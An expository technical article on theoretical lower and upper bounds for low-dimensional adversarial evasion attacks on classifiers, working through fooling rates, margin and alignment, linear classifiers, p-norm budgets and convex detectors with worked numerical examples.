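# How often low-dimensional evasion attacks can succeed: theoretical bounds across classifiers

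## What a low-dimensional evasion attack is and what a bound on it says

An evasion attack is a small change to the input of a trained classifier that makes the classifier assign a different label. In most research on such attacks, the attacker can alter every coordinate of the input. In a low-dimensional evasion attack, all changes must be combinations of k independent directions, where k is far smaller than the number d of coordinates. These attacks often work on real image classifiers. Theorists have tried to prove lower bounds on how often they succeed and, in fewer cases, upper bounds.

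Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits as 8 or 0. In MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, an image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of dimension d = 784. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on the photo collection ImageNet, has three numbers per pixel, so d = 150,528. The network computes one number from the image x, the score f(x), and classifies the image as 8 if the score is positive and as 0 otherwise. The score function f divides the input space into two decision regions, the positive region C′, where f(x) > 0, and the negative region C, where f(x) ≤ 0. The decision boundary is the set where f(x) = 0. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest at x, and its length is the rate of that rise. To attack an 8, the attacker adds a vector v, the perturbation,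 so that x + v lies in C. The budget ε is the maximum allowed length ‖v‖, and lengths are Euclidean by default.

Most of the theorems on low-dimensional attacks cover only two classes, but a network with ten classes computes ten scores. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of points where their scores are equal, so the difference between those scores can serve as f.

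An attacker may be limited to a few directions for practical reasons. An attacker who can see only the network's outputs has to find a useful direction by trial and error, and each trial requires a query. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) describes a method that draws its trial vectors from a small subspace and so needs fewer queries to reach a perturbation of a given size. Other attackers can change only part of the input. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that takes several kinds of data, with 500 input dimensions in total, where the attacker has access to 50. Still other attackers want a single perturbation that they can add to every image without computing a new one each time.

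### The fooling rate of a subspace

The exact definitions come from Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. Let V be a subspace of dimension k, and let X be an input drawn at random from the data. The fooling rate of V at budget ε is

$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)=P\Big(\min_{v\in V,\;\|v\|\le\varepsilon} f(X+v)\le 0 \;\Big|\; X\in C'\Big).$$

This is the share of positively labelled inputs that some allowed perturbation inside V moves into the negative region. Ignoring ties on the boundary, replacing f with −f gives the rate for attacks in the opposite direction, which may differ.

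For example, suppose a toy classifier has the score f(x) = 1 − x₁², so that only the first of 784 coordinates matters. Its positive region is the slab between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, and the inputs have x₁ spread evenly over that range. An attacker who can move inputs along the first axis with a budget of 0.5 can push out every input within 0.5 of a boundary, which gives a fooling rate of 50%. An attacker who can move inputs only along the other 783 axes can't change the score, so the fooling rate is zero at any budget.

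Because the definition uses a minimum, an input counts as fooled if a suitable perturbation exists, whether or not any known algorithm would find it. The fooling rate is therefore a supremum over all attackers who stay within V and the budget. The success rate measured by running an attack program against a real network depends on the program, and it cannot exceed the fooling rate for the same model, inputs, subspace and budget, provided that both count success in the same way.

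Papers often define a successful attack differently. The fooling rate counts changes in the model's prediction and ignores the true label. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in use by what they compare the new prediction with: the old prediction, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the altered input. The three definitions agree if the model was originally right and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Diochnos and colleagues also studied simple logical rules on random bit strings, where these conditions fail and the definitions give markedly different results.

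For image classifiers the conditions hold well enough most of the time, but anyone comparing a measured curve with a theorem must first check which images the curve counts as successes. Godfrey and colleagues count every image whose final label is wrong, including images that the network misclassified before the attack. A network with 20% error on clean images would then show 20% "success" at a budget of zero, where the fooling rate is zero by definition. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, avoid this by attacking only images that the network classifies correctly.

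### Margin, alignment and viable subspaces

Two quantities decide how far an attacker has to go. The margin of f at x is

$$m_f(x)=\frac{\max(f(x),0)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

the score divided by the length of the gradient. It estimates the distance from x to the boundary, on the assumption that the score keeps falling at its present rate. For a linear score the estimate is exact. In the slab it is not: at x₁ = 0.5 the score is 0.75 and the gradient has length 1, so the margin is 0.75, while the nearest wall is only 0.5 away. Near a wall the two numbers converge. In the middle of the slab, at x₁ = 0, the gradient vanishes and the margin has no value.

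The alignment of V at x measures how much of the gradient an attacker restricted to V can use. It is defined as ‖Π_V η(x)‖, where η(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ is the gradient scaled to length 1 and Π_V is the orthogonal projection onto V. The alignment ranges from 0, when the gradient is orthogonal to V, to 1, when the gradient lies in V.

The two fit together in one step of reasoning. The best first move inside V goes against the projected gradient. A step of length ε in that direction lowers the score by roughly ε times the alignment times ‖∇f(x)‖. The score reaches zero if this drop is at least f(x), or, after division by ‖∇f(x)‖, if

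$$m_f(x)\;\le\;\|\Pi_V\,\eta(x)\|\cdot\varepsilon .$$

With an alignment of 0.1, the attacker therefore needs about ten times the budget. Much of the mathematics in this field consists of bounding how far the true score can differ from its linear approximation.

Gradients differ from input to input, so one subspace can suit some inputs and be useless for others. Dohmatob and colleagues call V adversarially (α, δ)-viable if

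$$P\big(\|\Pi_V\,\eta(X)\|\ge\alpha \;\big|\; X\in C'\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta,$$

meaning that the alignment is at least α for all but a share δ of the positive inputs. If V is itself random, the probability runs over the choice of V as well. Viability involves neither the budget nor the margin. A viable subspace can still have a fooling rate of zero if every input sits deep inside its region.

If the alignment is exactly zero and f is convex, the attacker cannot succeed. A convex function lies on or above its tangent plane, so f(x + v) ≥ f(x) > 0 for every v orthogonal to the gradient. If f is not convex, an attack may still succeed, so low alignment alone does not prove that a classifier is safe. For example, the score f(x) = 1 + x₂ − x₁² has a gradient along the second axis at the origin, but a step of length 1 along the first axis reduces the score to zero.

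### Four attackers

"An attack in a k-dimensional subspace" can mean four things, and results about one of them often get quoted for another.

An attacker with a random subspace chooses V without using any information about the classifier or the input. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) draws independent vectors uniformly from the unit sphere and lets V be their span. The attacker then looks for the best v in V for each input. Theorems about this attacker usually concern the fooling rate averaged over the draw of V. Godfrey and colleagues drew a new random subspace for every image in their experiments, which estimates the same average because the draw doesn't depend on the image.

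An attacker who knows the model can do better by choosing V deliberately, for instance by computing gradients at many inputs and keeping the directions they share. The attacker then uses the same V for every input and varies only the vector within it.

Other work builds a new subspace for each input. To map how many separate directions lead from a test image across the boundary, Paiton and colleagues search for the shortest perturbation that reaches it, then for the shortest one orthogonal to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an earlier search for orthogonal directions of this kind. But the dimension of such a subspace barely restricts an attacker. An attacker who can choose a new line for each x can choose the line spanned by the perturbation an unrestricted attacker would use, and so matches the fooling rate of the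 whole space with k = 1. The value of k matters only when something else limits the choice of subspace, such as a rule that every direction must be a single pixel.

The last of the four uses a single fixed vector, the same for every input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one v of limited size that changes the label of most images when added to all of them. Dohmatob and colleagues describe this as the case k = 1, which is a little loose, because an attacker with a one-dimensional subspace can still choose the sign and length of the step for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did adapt the length to each image in one experiment, while keeping the direction fixed, but they flagged this as a modified notion. A guarantee that a fixed vector succeeds carries over to any subspace that contains it, at the same budget, but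 the reverse does not hold.

In the slab with a budget of 0.5, the four come out like this:

| Attacker | What may vary from input to input | Share of inputs fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace, k = 49 | The vector inside V | About 12% on average |
| Fixed subspace, the first axis, k = 1 | Sign and length of the step | 50% |
| New line for each input, k = 1 | Everything | 50% |
| Single fixed vector | Nothing | 25% at best |

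The random subspace has an alignment near √(49/784) = 1/4, so a budget of 0.5 moves an input about 0.125 along the axis that affects the score. The fixed vector pushes every input towards the same boundary, which is the wrong direction for inputs nearer the other one. The two middle rows tie only because all gradients of this score lie on one axis. If the boundary curves around the data, an attacker who can choose a new line each time does better.

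### Which way a bound cuts

A proven lower bound on the fooling rate means that the best attacker in V succeeds at least that often. Better training can lower this minimum only by changing the quantities in the bound, for example by enlarging the margins. A proven upper bound means that no attacker in V succeeds more often than that, even with attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Most of the known results are lower bounds. Those of Dohmatob and colleagues have, roughly, the form

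$$\mathbb{E}_V\,\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\;\ge\;P\big(m_f(X)\le\bar\alpha\,\varepsilon \;\big|\; X\in C'\big)-\delta-\gamma .$$

Here ᾱ is the alignment α reduced to account for the curvature of f, δ is the share of inputs where the alignment falls short, and γ is the share where the gradient is too small for the argument to work. The paper's one upper bound assumes that f is convex and that the alignment stays below some level at *every* positive input, whereas the lower bounds allow a few bad inputs and are weakened by δ to account for them. An upper bound can fail if its proof overlooks a single escape direction, which partly explains why there are so few upper bounds.

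A bound on the average over random subspaces is also weaker than a bound for each subspace. If the average fooling rate is at least 99%, at most a tenth of the subspaces can have a rate of 90% or less, but the attack could still fail completely on a few.

Suppose a theorem guarantees a fooling rate of 60%, and an attack program succeeds on 45% of a large test set. This does not refute the theorem. If the premises hold, perturbations exist for at least another 15% of the inputs and the program missed them. Otherwise a premise is false for this network. Its gradient may turn more sharply than the theorem allows, or the alignment estimate may come from too few inputs. A stronger attack is the natural next test, because the measurement alone doesn't distinguish a weak attack from a false premise. A measured rate *above* an upper bound is stronger evidence of a problem, because a weak attack can't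 explain it. Either a premise is false or the bound and the measured rate are for different quantities.

A measured rate above a lower bound is expected, so it tests little. In the experiments of Dohmatob and colleagues, the measured success rates of an attack by projected gradient descent (repeated small steps that lower the score, each pulled back inside the budget) always exceeded the predicted minimum. They attribute the gap to using only first-order information about f, which makes the bound too cautious for neural networks. This explanation is plausible. But a network that violates the bound's premises could exceed the minimum just as easily, so the results are consistent with the bound without showing that its premises hold.

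### Attackers who may use every direction

The best-known impossibility theorems concern attackers with all d directions at their disposal. They rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set that fills half of the space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, give a clean version for data on the unit sphere. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. The rest of the sphere then has measure at least one half, and by an isoperimetric inequality its ε-expansion (all points within distance ε of it) is at least as large as the ε-expansion of a half sphere, which covers almost everything when d is large. Only points outside this expansion are safe. If the density of the class is nowhere more than U times the uniform density, a random member of the class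 is misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

$$1-U\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

For d = 784, a uniform class (U = 1) and a perturbation of a tenth of the radius, the bound is almost 99% for every classifier. On the unit cube, which contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the corresponding bound is 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noticed that the exponent in the printed theorem is wrong and took the correct one from its proof.

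The theorem's weak point is U. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) showed that robust classifiers can exist when each class is concentrated in a tiny volume far from the others, and that some such concentration is necessary for robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then estimated the volumes for three sets of images at several resolutions. The classes occupied so little of the cube that U was very large and the guaranteed probability fell below zero, so the theorem does not explain why classifiers of these images are vulnerable. Attacks still became easier as resolution grew, at least per pixel. For one classifier of seed photographs, the mean squared change that sufficed to fool it on 90% of the images fell about tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The total Euclidean length of the change roughly doubled because the larger images have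 39 times as many coordinates.

For an attacker restricted to a subspace, the argument breaks down earlier, even if the data are spread evenly. Let C be the half of the cube where x₁ ≤ 1/2, and let V consist of all directions that leave x₁ unchanged. Although V has 783 of the 784 dimensions, expanding C along V adds no points to it, so the fooling rate is zero at every budget. The isoperimetric inequality bounds the growth of a set that expands in all directions. An attacker restricted to V can reach only points in the slice through x parallel to V, and that slice may contain no points of C, however large C is. The volume of the regions therefore doesn't determine the fooling rate, and a theorem about subspaces has to account for how V lies relative to the boundary.

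## Linear classifiers, where the fooling rate can be computed exactly

A linear classifier has the score f(x) = w·x − b, where w is a vector with one weight per coordinate and b is a number. The decision boundary is flat, so the two decision regions are half-spaces. The gradient is w at every input, so the linear approximation used for the margin and the alignment is exact, and the fooling rate can be derived in a few lines.

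### The half-space formula

Divide w and b by the length of w, which changes no labels and gives w length 1. The margin of a positive input is then w·x − b, its exact distance from the boundary. Adding a vector v changes the score by w·v. If v lies in V, this equals (Π_V w)·v, because the part of w orthogonal to V contributes nothing. Among all vectors in V of length at most ε, the one that lowers the score most points against Π_V w, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it lowers the score by ε‖Π_V w‖. The attack succeeds exactly when this drop is at least as large as the margin, so

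$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)=P\big(m_f(X)\le \|\Pi_V w\|\,\varepsilon \;\big|\; X\in C'\big).$$

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and an attacker can change only the first coordinate, the alignment is 0.6. Moving an input at distance 3 to the boundary then takes a budget of 3/0.6 = 5, since a step of −5 along the first axis lowers the score by 0.6 × 5 = 3.

An attacker in V with budget ε fools exactly the inputs that an unrestricted attacker could fool with the smaller budget ‖Π_V w‖ε. This holds for any data distribution, because the distribution affects the fooling rate only through the margins.

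Guo (2020) proved the lower-bound half of this formula for standard Gaussian data in Lemma 2.2 of a Cornell doctoral thesis, *Threats and Countermeasures in Machine Learning Applications*. Dohmatob and colleagues, including Guo, extended it to arbitrary data in their Proposition 1. They state it with "≥" because their proof considers only attackers who add the same v to every input. For a half-space, this restriction does not lower the fooling rate, since the best v is the same for every positive input. The paper's upper bound for convex scores also coincides with the lower bound here, because a linear score is convex and its alignment is the same everywhere.

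A single fixed vector v therefore fools as many inputs in the positive class as the whole subspace that contains it. It fools none in the negative class, because it pushes them further from the boundary. To fool both classes, an attacker has to know which side of the boundary each input is on and flip the sign of v accordingly.

### Why a random subspace has alignment near √(k/d)

Suppose the attacker draws V uniformly at random, without knowing w. The alignment ‖Π_V w‖ is then a random number that is hard to work with directly because V is a complicated random object. In *Elementary Proof of Johnson and Lindenstrauss* (2003), Dasgupta and Gupta fix the subspace and randomize the vector instead. Only the angle between the two matters, so projecting a fixed unit vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace gives a length with the same distribution as projecting a random unit vector y onto a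 fixed one. They use the span of the first k coordinate axes as the fixed subspace.

The squared length of the projection is now y₁² + … + y_k². All d squares add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same mean, 1/d. The mean of the squared length is therefore k/d, which puts the length itself near √(k/d). *Robustness of classifiers* uses the same exchange together with Dasgupta and Gupta's bound on how far the squared length strays from its mean. In *Robustness of classifiers* the bound reads, for any β < 1,

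$$P\Big(\|\Pi_V w\|^2\le \beta\,\tfrac{k}{d}\Big)\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{k}{2}\,(1-\beta+\ln\beta)\Big),$$

and for β > 1 the same expression bounds the probability that the squared length is at least βk/d.

Dohmatob and colleagues state the lower half in a simpler form. For any t between 0 and √(k/d),

$$\|\Pi_V w\|\;\ge\;\sqrt{k/d}-t\quad\text{with probability at least } 1-2e^{-t^2d/2}.$$

This follows from the previous bound with room to spare. Write s = t√(d/k) for the shortfall as a fraction of √(k/d), and set β = (1 − s)². Since ln(1 − s) ≤ −s − s²/2, the exponent comes out at −t²d or lower, twice what the theorem needs. Combining the estimate with the half-space formula gives, with the same probability over the draw of V,

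$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\;\ge\;P\big(m_f(X)\le(\sqrt{k/d}-t)\,\varepsilon\;\big|\;X\in C'\big).$$

In terms of s, the failure probability is 2exp(−s²k/2), so for a given s, how reliably a random subspace reaches its typical alignment depends on k and not on d. With k = 28, the alignment falls below half of √(k/d) in at most 6% of draws. With k = 388, this practically never happens. With k = 1, the bound gives no information, because s is less than 1 and the "failure probability" is therefore above 1 for every permitted t.

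### A worked case with Gaussian data

Dohmatob and colleagues illustrate the formula with inputs whose coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and a boundary through the origin (b = 0). Half of the inputs are positive. The number w·X is itself a standard normal variable, so the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)=2\,\Phi\big(\|\Pi_V w\|\,\varepsilon\big)-1,$$

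where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the alignment times the budget equals 1, the fooling rate is 2Φ(1) − 1, about 68%. A random subspace of dimension k = √d has an alignment near d^(−1/4), so a budget of d^(1/4) is enough.

Both numbers are small compared with the length of the input. A typical input has length √d, so the perturbation is shorter by a factor of d^(1/4), which grows with d. For d = 784, the budget is about 5.3 and the typical input length is 28. For d = 150,528, the size of a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, they are about 20 and 388. This comparison makes the attack look a little more impressive than it is, because nearly all of the input's length comes from directions that the classifier ignores, and along w a typical input is only about one unit from the boundary.

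Other values of k require a budget of about √(d/k) for the same 68%:

| Dimension k of the random subspace | Share of all directions | Budget that fools about 68% | Budget relative to a typical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | about 388 (order of magnitude only) | 100% |
| 388 | 0.26% | 20 | 5% |
| 1,505 | 1% | 10 | 2.6% |
| 15,053 | 10% | 3.2 | 0.8% |
| 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 0.26% |

*Robustness of classifiers* extends the factor √(d/k) to linear classifiers with many classes and highlights the case of an attacker limited to 1% of the directions. The perturbation then needs to be only ten times as large, so it may still be invisible if the original was tiny.

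At k = 1, the alignment varies so much between lines that a single figure is of little use. With a budget of 388, the fooling rate of a random line is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it averages 50%, not 68%. Fooling 68% of the positive inputs requires a budget above 575 for half of all lines, and above 3,000 for one line in ten.

The estimate is much more precise at k = 388. The two tail bounds place the alignment within 20% of √(k/d) for all but about one subspace in two million. At the budget in the table, these subspaces have fooling rates between roughly 58% and 77%, and the upper figure is a proven limit for any attacker confined to one of them.

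The 68% is an estimate for a typical subspace. It corresponds to t = 0, where the theorem guarantees nothing. A guarantee needs a positive t, and a larger t lowers the minimum alignment but makes a random subspace more likely to reach it. For d = 784, k = 28 and a budget of 5.3, the best choice of t guarantees an average fooling rate of about 32%, while the true average is about 67%. For d = 150,528 and k = 388, the guarantee rises to about 59%. So a bound for random subspaces can be about half the true rate even for a linear classifier, where the formula for each subspace is exact. Part of the gap comes from the simplified tail estimate. For d = 784, Dasgupta and Gupta's sharper bound raises the guarantee to about 47%, and the exact tail probability would raise it to about 52%. Most of the remaining gap arises because the bound uses only the chosen minimum alignment for each subspace, although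 most subspaces have more.

The table's other assumption is that the data lie close to the boundary. Standard Gaussian data form a single cloud that the boundary cuts in half, whereas a useful classifier usually separates classes that are some distance apart. If each class instead forms its own Gaussian cloud, with centres 3 units on either side of the boundary, an alignment and budget whose product is 1 fool only about 2% of the positive class. Reaching 68% takes about 3.5 times the budgets in the table, or 35 instead of 10 for a random 1% of the directions. The ratios between the rows stay the same because they depend only on the alignment.

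Moving the boundary also makes the two classes unequal. With a single Gaussian cloud and b = 2, only 2.3% of inputs are positive, and most of these lie just across the boundary. An attack with a product of 1 fools the classifier on 94% of them, but on only 14% of the negative inputs. A fooling rate for a linear classifier is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class the attacker starts from.

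### Subspaces that are not typical

The factor √(k/d) applies to a uniformly random subspace. A particular subspace can be far better or far worse for the attacker, and the half-space formula also applies in those cases.

If V contains w, the alignment is 1 and the attacker loses nothing by staying in V, even if V is only the line through w. The 2022 preprint of Dohmatob and colleagues notes that the gradients of a linear classifier span only this line, so an attacker can find it by computing the gradient at a single input. In the Gaussian example with d = 150,528, this attacker reaches 68% with a budget of 1, while an attacker restricted to a random line needs a budget of about 388. Partial knowledge of w also helps a lot. A guess whose cosine with w is only 0.1 gives an alignment of 0.1 with k = 1, and a random subspace would need about 1,505 dimensions to match it.

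If V is orthogonal to w, no budget suffices, even if V has d − 1 dimensions. But this case is exceptional. A *random* subspace of d − 1 dimensions has an alignment very close to 1, because the one direction it leaves out is almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to w. Two subspaces of the same dimension can therefore have very different fooling rates, with one at zero and the other at almost the full rate.

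Coordinate subspaces are a subtler problem, and they matter in practice because an attacker who controls some of the pixels or sensors has this kind of subspace. Suppose w lies along one coordinate axis, so that the classifier depends on a single pixel, and the attacker gets k coordinates chosen at random. The alignment is 1 if those coordinates include the decisive one, which happens with probability k/d, and 0 otherwise. The mean *squared* alignment is therefore k/d, just as for a uniformly random subspace, but the alignment is never near √(k/d).

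With d = 150,528, k = 388 and a budget of 20, a uniformly random subspace fools the classifier on about 68% of the positive inputs in the Gaussian example. A random set of 388 coordinates averages only 0.26%, because it fools the classifier on practically all of the positive inputs in 0.26% of draws and on none in the rest. The proof for random subspaces does not apply to random coordinates because it requires V to be equally likely to point in every direction, and a random set of coordinates always lines up with the axes.

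At the other extreme, if all the weights have the same absolute value, every set of k coordinates has an alignment of exactly √(k/d). Real weights fall between the two. How close a random set's alignment usually comes to √(k/d) depends on how many important coordinates the set is expected to include. If the weight is spread evenly over 388 of the 150,528 coordinates and the attacker controls 388 chosen at random, the set includes one important coordinate on average and none in about 37% of draws. If the weight is spread over 1,000 coordinates and the attacker controls 1,505, the expected number is ten, and the alignment is usually fairly close to the predicted 0.1.

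### Other ways of measuring the budget

Euclidean length is not always the natural limit. An attacker may be allowed to change each pixel by at most some amount, or may have a limit on the sum of all changes. The p-norm covers these cases:

$$\|v\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with p = 2 for Euclidean length, p = 1 for the sum of the absolute changes, and p = ∞ for the largest single change.

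Godfrey and colleagues work out the smallest perturbation that takes an input to the boundary of a linear classifier in any of these norms. In their Lemma 6.3, U is a matrix that maps k-dimensional vectors onto V without changing their p-norm. The smallest p-norm of a successful perturbation is then

$$\min_{v\in V,\;f(x+v)=0}\|v\|_p=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|U^{\top}w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The q-norm in the denominator is the dual norm, which measures how far a perturbation of p-norm 1 in V can move the score. This follows from Hölder's inequality, which replaces the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used in the Euclidean argument. The paper's proof reaches the same result using Lagrange multipliers. For p = 2, the denominator is ‖Π_V w‖ and the formula reduces to the one for half-spaces.

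The condition on U restricts the choice of V when p ≠ 2. In the published version, Godfrey and colleagues say that V must then be a coordinate subspace. This is slightly too strong, since the condition also holds for any single line and for a subspace in which separate blocks of pixels each change as a unit. But it fails for a general k-dimensional subspace. For such a V, the denominator has to be the largest change in score that a perturbation in V of p-norm 1 can produce, which has no equally simple formula.

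Suppose an attacker controls a set S of coordinates. With a limit on each coordinate (p = ∞, q = 1), the best attack moves every coordinate in S by the full amount, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights in S. With a Euclidean limit, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in S. With a limit on the total change (p = 1, q = ∞), the best attack changes only the coordinate in S with the largest absolute weight, and the denominator is that absolute weight. These formulas allow x + v to be any point in the input space. Requiring pixel values to stay between 0 and 1 can only lower the fooling rate.

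### From the dual norm to a single combined variable

Godfrey and colleagues use the lemma to predict how budget and dimension trade off. If S is a random set of k coordinates, each weight has a chance of k/d of being in it, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|U^{\top}w\|_q^q=\frac kd\,\|w\|_q^q .$$

This is exact for every finite q. They then take q-th roots and conclude that the mean of ‖Uᵀw‖_q is (k/d)^(1/q)‖w‖_q. With this mean in place of the random denominator, the attack succeeds when |f(x)| is at most ε(k/d)^(1/q)‖w‖_q. For a given classifier and dataset, the success rate would depend on ε and k only through the combined variable

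$$\varepsilon\,(k/d)^{1/q}.$$

Taking the roots is not valid in general, because it replaces the mean of a root with the root of a mean. For q > 1, the mean of the root is smaller unless every draw of S gives the same value. The equation therefore gives an upper bound on the average denominator and overstates how useful a random set of coordinates is to the attacker. The error is zero when all weights have the same size, but large when w lies on one axis. For p = 2 and 1% of the coordinates, the mean alignment is then 0.01, while the formula gives 0.1.

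For p = ∞ this problem disappears, since q = 1 and there is no root to take. The other substitution, which replaces a random denominator with a mean, can still fail by itself. Suppose again that w lies on one axis and the data are Gaussian, and that the attacker controls 1% of the coordinates with a limit of 100 on each. The combined variable is 1, which predicts a fooling rate of 68%. The actual average is 1%, because the attacker succeeds on every input when they control the decisive coordinate and on none otherwise. Both substitutions are harmless when S contains many weights of comparable size, because their sum then hardly varies from draw to draw. The combined variable is therefore best treated as a prediction for classifiers whose weights are spread over many coordinates, and Godfrey and colleagues present the linear classifier as a toy model for this purpose.

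For p = 1 the prediction fails even for well-spread weights. Here 1/q = 0, so (k/d)^(1/q) equals 1 for every k, but the number of coordinates does matter because the largest of k randomly chosen weights is usually smaller than the largest of all d. The argument from averages doesn't apply to a maximum, which isn't a sum of contributions from each coordinate.

Godfrey and colleagues propose a different estimate for this case. They assume that the weights come from a normal distribution and approximate the largest of n absolute weights by the value that a single one exceeds with probability 1/n. The ratio of these values for n = k and n = d then replaces (k/d)^(1/q). With d = 150,528, the budget must grow by the following factors, compared with an attacker who controls every coordinate:

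| Limit on the perturbation | 10% of coordinates | 1% of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (p = ∞) | 10 | 100 |
| Euclidean length (p = 2) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Total change (p = 1), normal weights | 1.1 | 1.3 |

An attacker with a per-pixel limit who can change only a random 1% of the coordinates needs 100 times the budget, because the unrestricted attack changes every coordinate at once. An attacker with a limit on the total change uses only one coordinate, and a random 1% nearly always contains one that is almost as good as the best. The estimate in the last row is the least reliable. It treats the k weights and the full set of d weights as independent samples, although the k weights are among the d, and Godfrey and colleagues call this step crude. It also assumes that the weights are normally distributed, which makes the largest ones close in size. If one weight is ten times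 as large as any other, an attacker with a random 1% of the coordinates misses it 99% of the time and then needs at least ten times the budget.

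## Balls, ellipsoids and other convex targets

If the boundary is flat, an attacker with a large enough budget can fool the classifier on every input unless V is orthogonal to w. But some inputs can be out of reach at any budget when the boundary is curved and the attacker has to move the input into a bounded convex region. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, as half-spaces, balls and solid ellipsoids do.

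Some real detectors have such a region. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) lists anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a hypersphere, and detectors that fit a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave, such as a Gaussian) to normal data and raise an alarm where the density is low. An intruder starts outside the convex region and has to get in.

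### The tangent argument

Suppose the score f is convex and differentiable, x is a positive input, and the attacker has found a vector v in V, of length at most ε, with f(x + v) ≤ 0. Since f lies on or above its tangent planes,

$$0\;\ge\; f(x+v)\;\ge\; f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot v\;\ge\; f(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\Pi_V\nabla f(x)\| .$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as for the half-space. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives m_f(x) ≤ ‖Π_V η(x)‖ε. For a general classifier this inequality is only a rough test of whether an attack will work. For a convex score, no attack can succeed without it. The fooling rate therefore has the upper bound

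$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\;\le\;P\big(m_f(X)\le\|\Pi_V\eta(X)\|\,\varepsilon\;\big|\;X\in C'\big).$$

Theorem 4 of Dohmatob and colleagues replaces the alignment at each input with a single cap. If the alignment is at most α̃ at every positive input, then

$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\;\le\;P\big(m_f(X)\le\tilde\alpha\,\varepsilon\;\big|\;X\in C'\big).$$

Since no alignment exceeds 1, the 2022 preprint adds that P(m_f(X) ≤ ε | X ∈ C′) is an upper bound for every subspace.

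The printed proof has a gap because it assumes that the shortest route from x to C within V runs straight against the projected gradient, which is not always true. For example, suppose the target is the ellipse x₁² + 100x₂² ≤ 1, the input is (2, 0.1) and the attacker can move anywhere in the plane. The gradient of the natural score is (2, 10), and the line through the input in that direction misses the ellipse, even though the ellipse is only about 1 away. The theorem still holds because the Cauchy–Schwarz step applies to every v in V.

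The theorem needs a convex *score*, not just a convex target region. Passing a linear score through tanh leaves both decision regions unchanged but flattens the score far from the boundary. At a distance of 3, the new score's margin is about 101, so the theorem's formula would rule out any attack with a budget below 101, even though a budget of 3 is enough. The distance to any closed convex region is a convex score, so a version of the bound always exists for such regions. But it uses true distances, which are harder to compute than a network's own margins.

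### How much of the space around a ball an attacker can use

For a ball of radius r around the origin, Dohmatob and colleagues use the score f(x) = (‖x‖² − r²)/2. Its gradient at x is x itself, and the margin is

$$m_f(x)=\tfrac12\,(\|x\|-r)\Big(1+\frac{r}{\|x\|}\Big),$$

which lies between half the distance to the ball and the full distance. The alignment is ‖Π_V x‖/‖x‖.

Every subspace, even a line, contains points outside the ball where the alignment is 1. The cap α̃ must therefore be 1, so Theorem 4 gives the same bound for an attacker limited to one direction as for an attacker who can use every direction. The pointwise condition, ‖x‖² − r² ≤ 2ε‖Π_V x‖, still depends on V and is much harder to satisfy when little of x lies in V. A compromise is to let the cap fail for a share δ of the positive inputs and add δ to the bound.

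For a ball, the exact fooling rate is also within reach. The following calculation does not come from the papers, but it needs only Pythagoras's theorem. Write x = a + b, where a = Π_V x lies in V and b is orthogonal to V. The attacker can shorten a but cannot change b, so the attack succeeds exactly when

$$\max(\|a\|-\varepsilon,\,0)^2+\|b\|^2\;\le\;r^2 .$$

If b is longer than r, no budget suffices. If it is not, the attacker never needs a budget larger than ‖a‖.

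For a random V, ‖b‖² is close to (1 − k/d)‖x‖², so the attacker can move x into the ball only if ‖x‖ is at most about r/√(1 − k/d). With d = 784 and k = 28, this limit is 1.8% larger than r. An attacker who starts at ‖x‖ = 2r needs k to be about three quarters of d.

Now let the data be standard Gaussian, with r = √d and k = √d. About half of the inputs lie outside the ball. Write χ²ₙ for the sum of the squares of n independent standard normal variables. Then ‖X‖² is distributed as χ²_d and ‖b‖² as χ²_{d−k}, whichever V the attacker has, because Gaussian data look the same from every direction. With an unlimited budget, the fooling rate is

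$$1-\frac{P(\chi^2_{d-k}>d)}{P(\chi^2_d>d)} .$$

As d grows, this success rate tends to 2Φ(1/√2) − 1, or about 52%. It is 53% for d = 784 and 52% for d = 150,528. Nearly half of the outside inputs are therefore safe from this attacker at any budget, whereas an attacker who can use all 784 directions fools the classifier on 99.5% of the outside inputs with a budget of 2.

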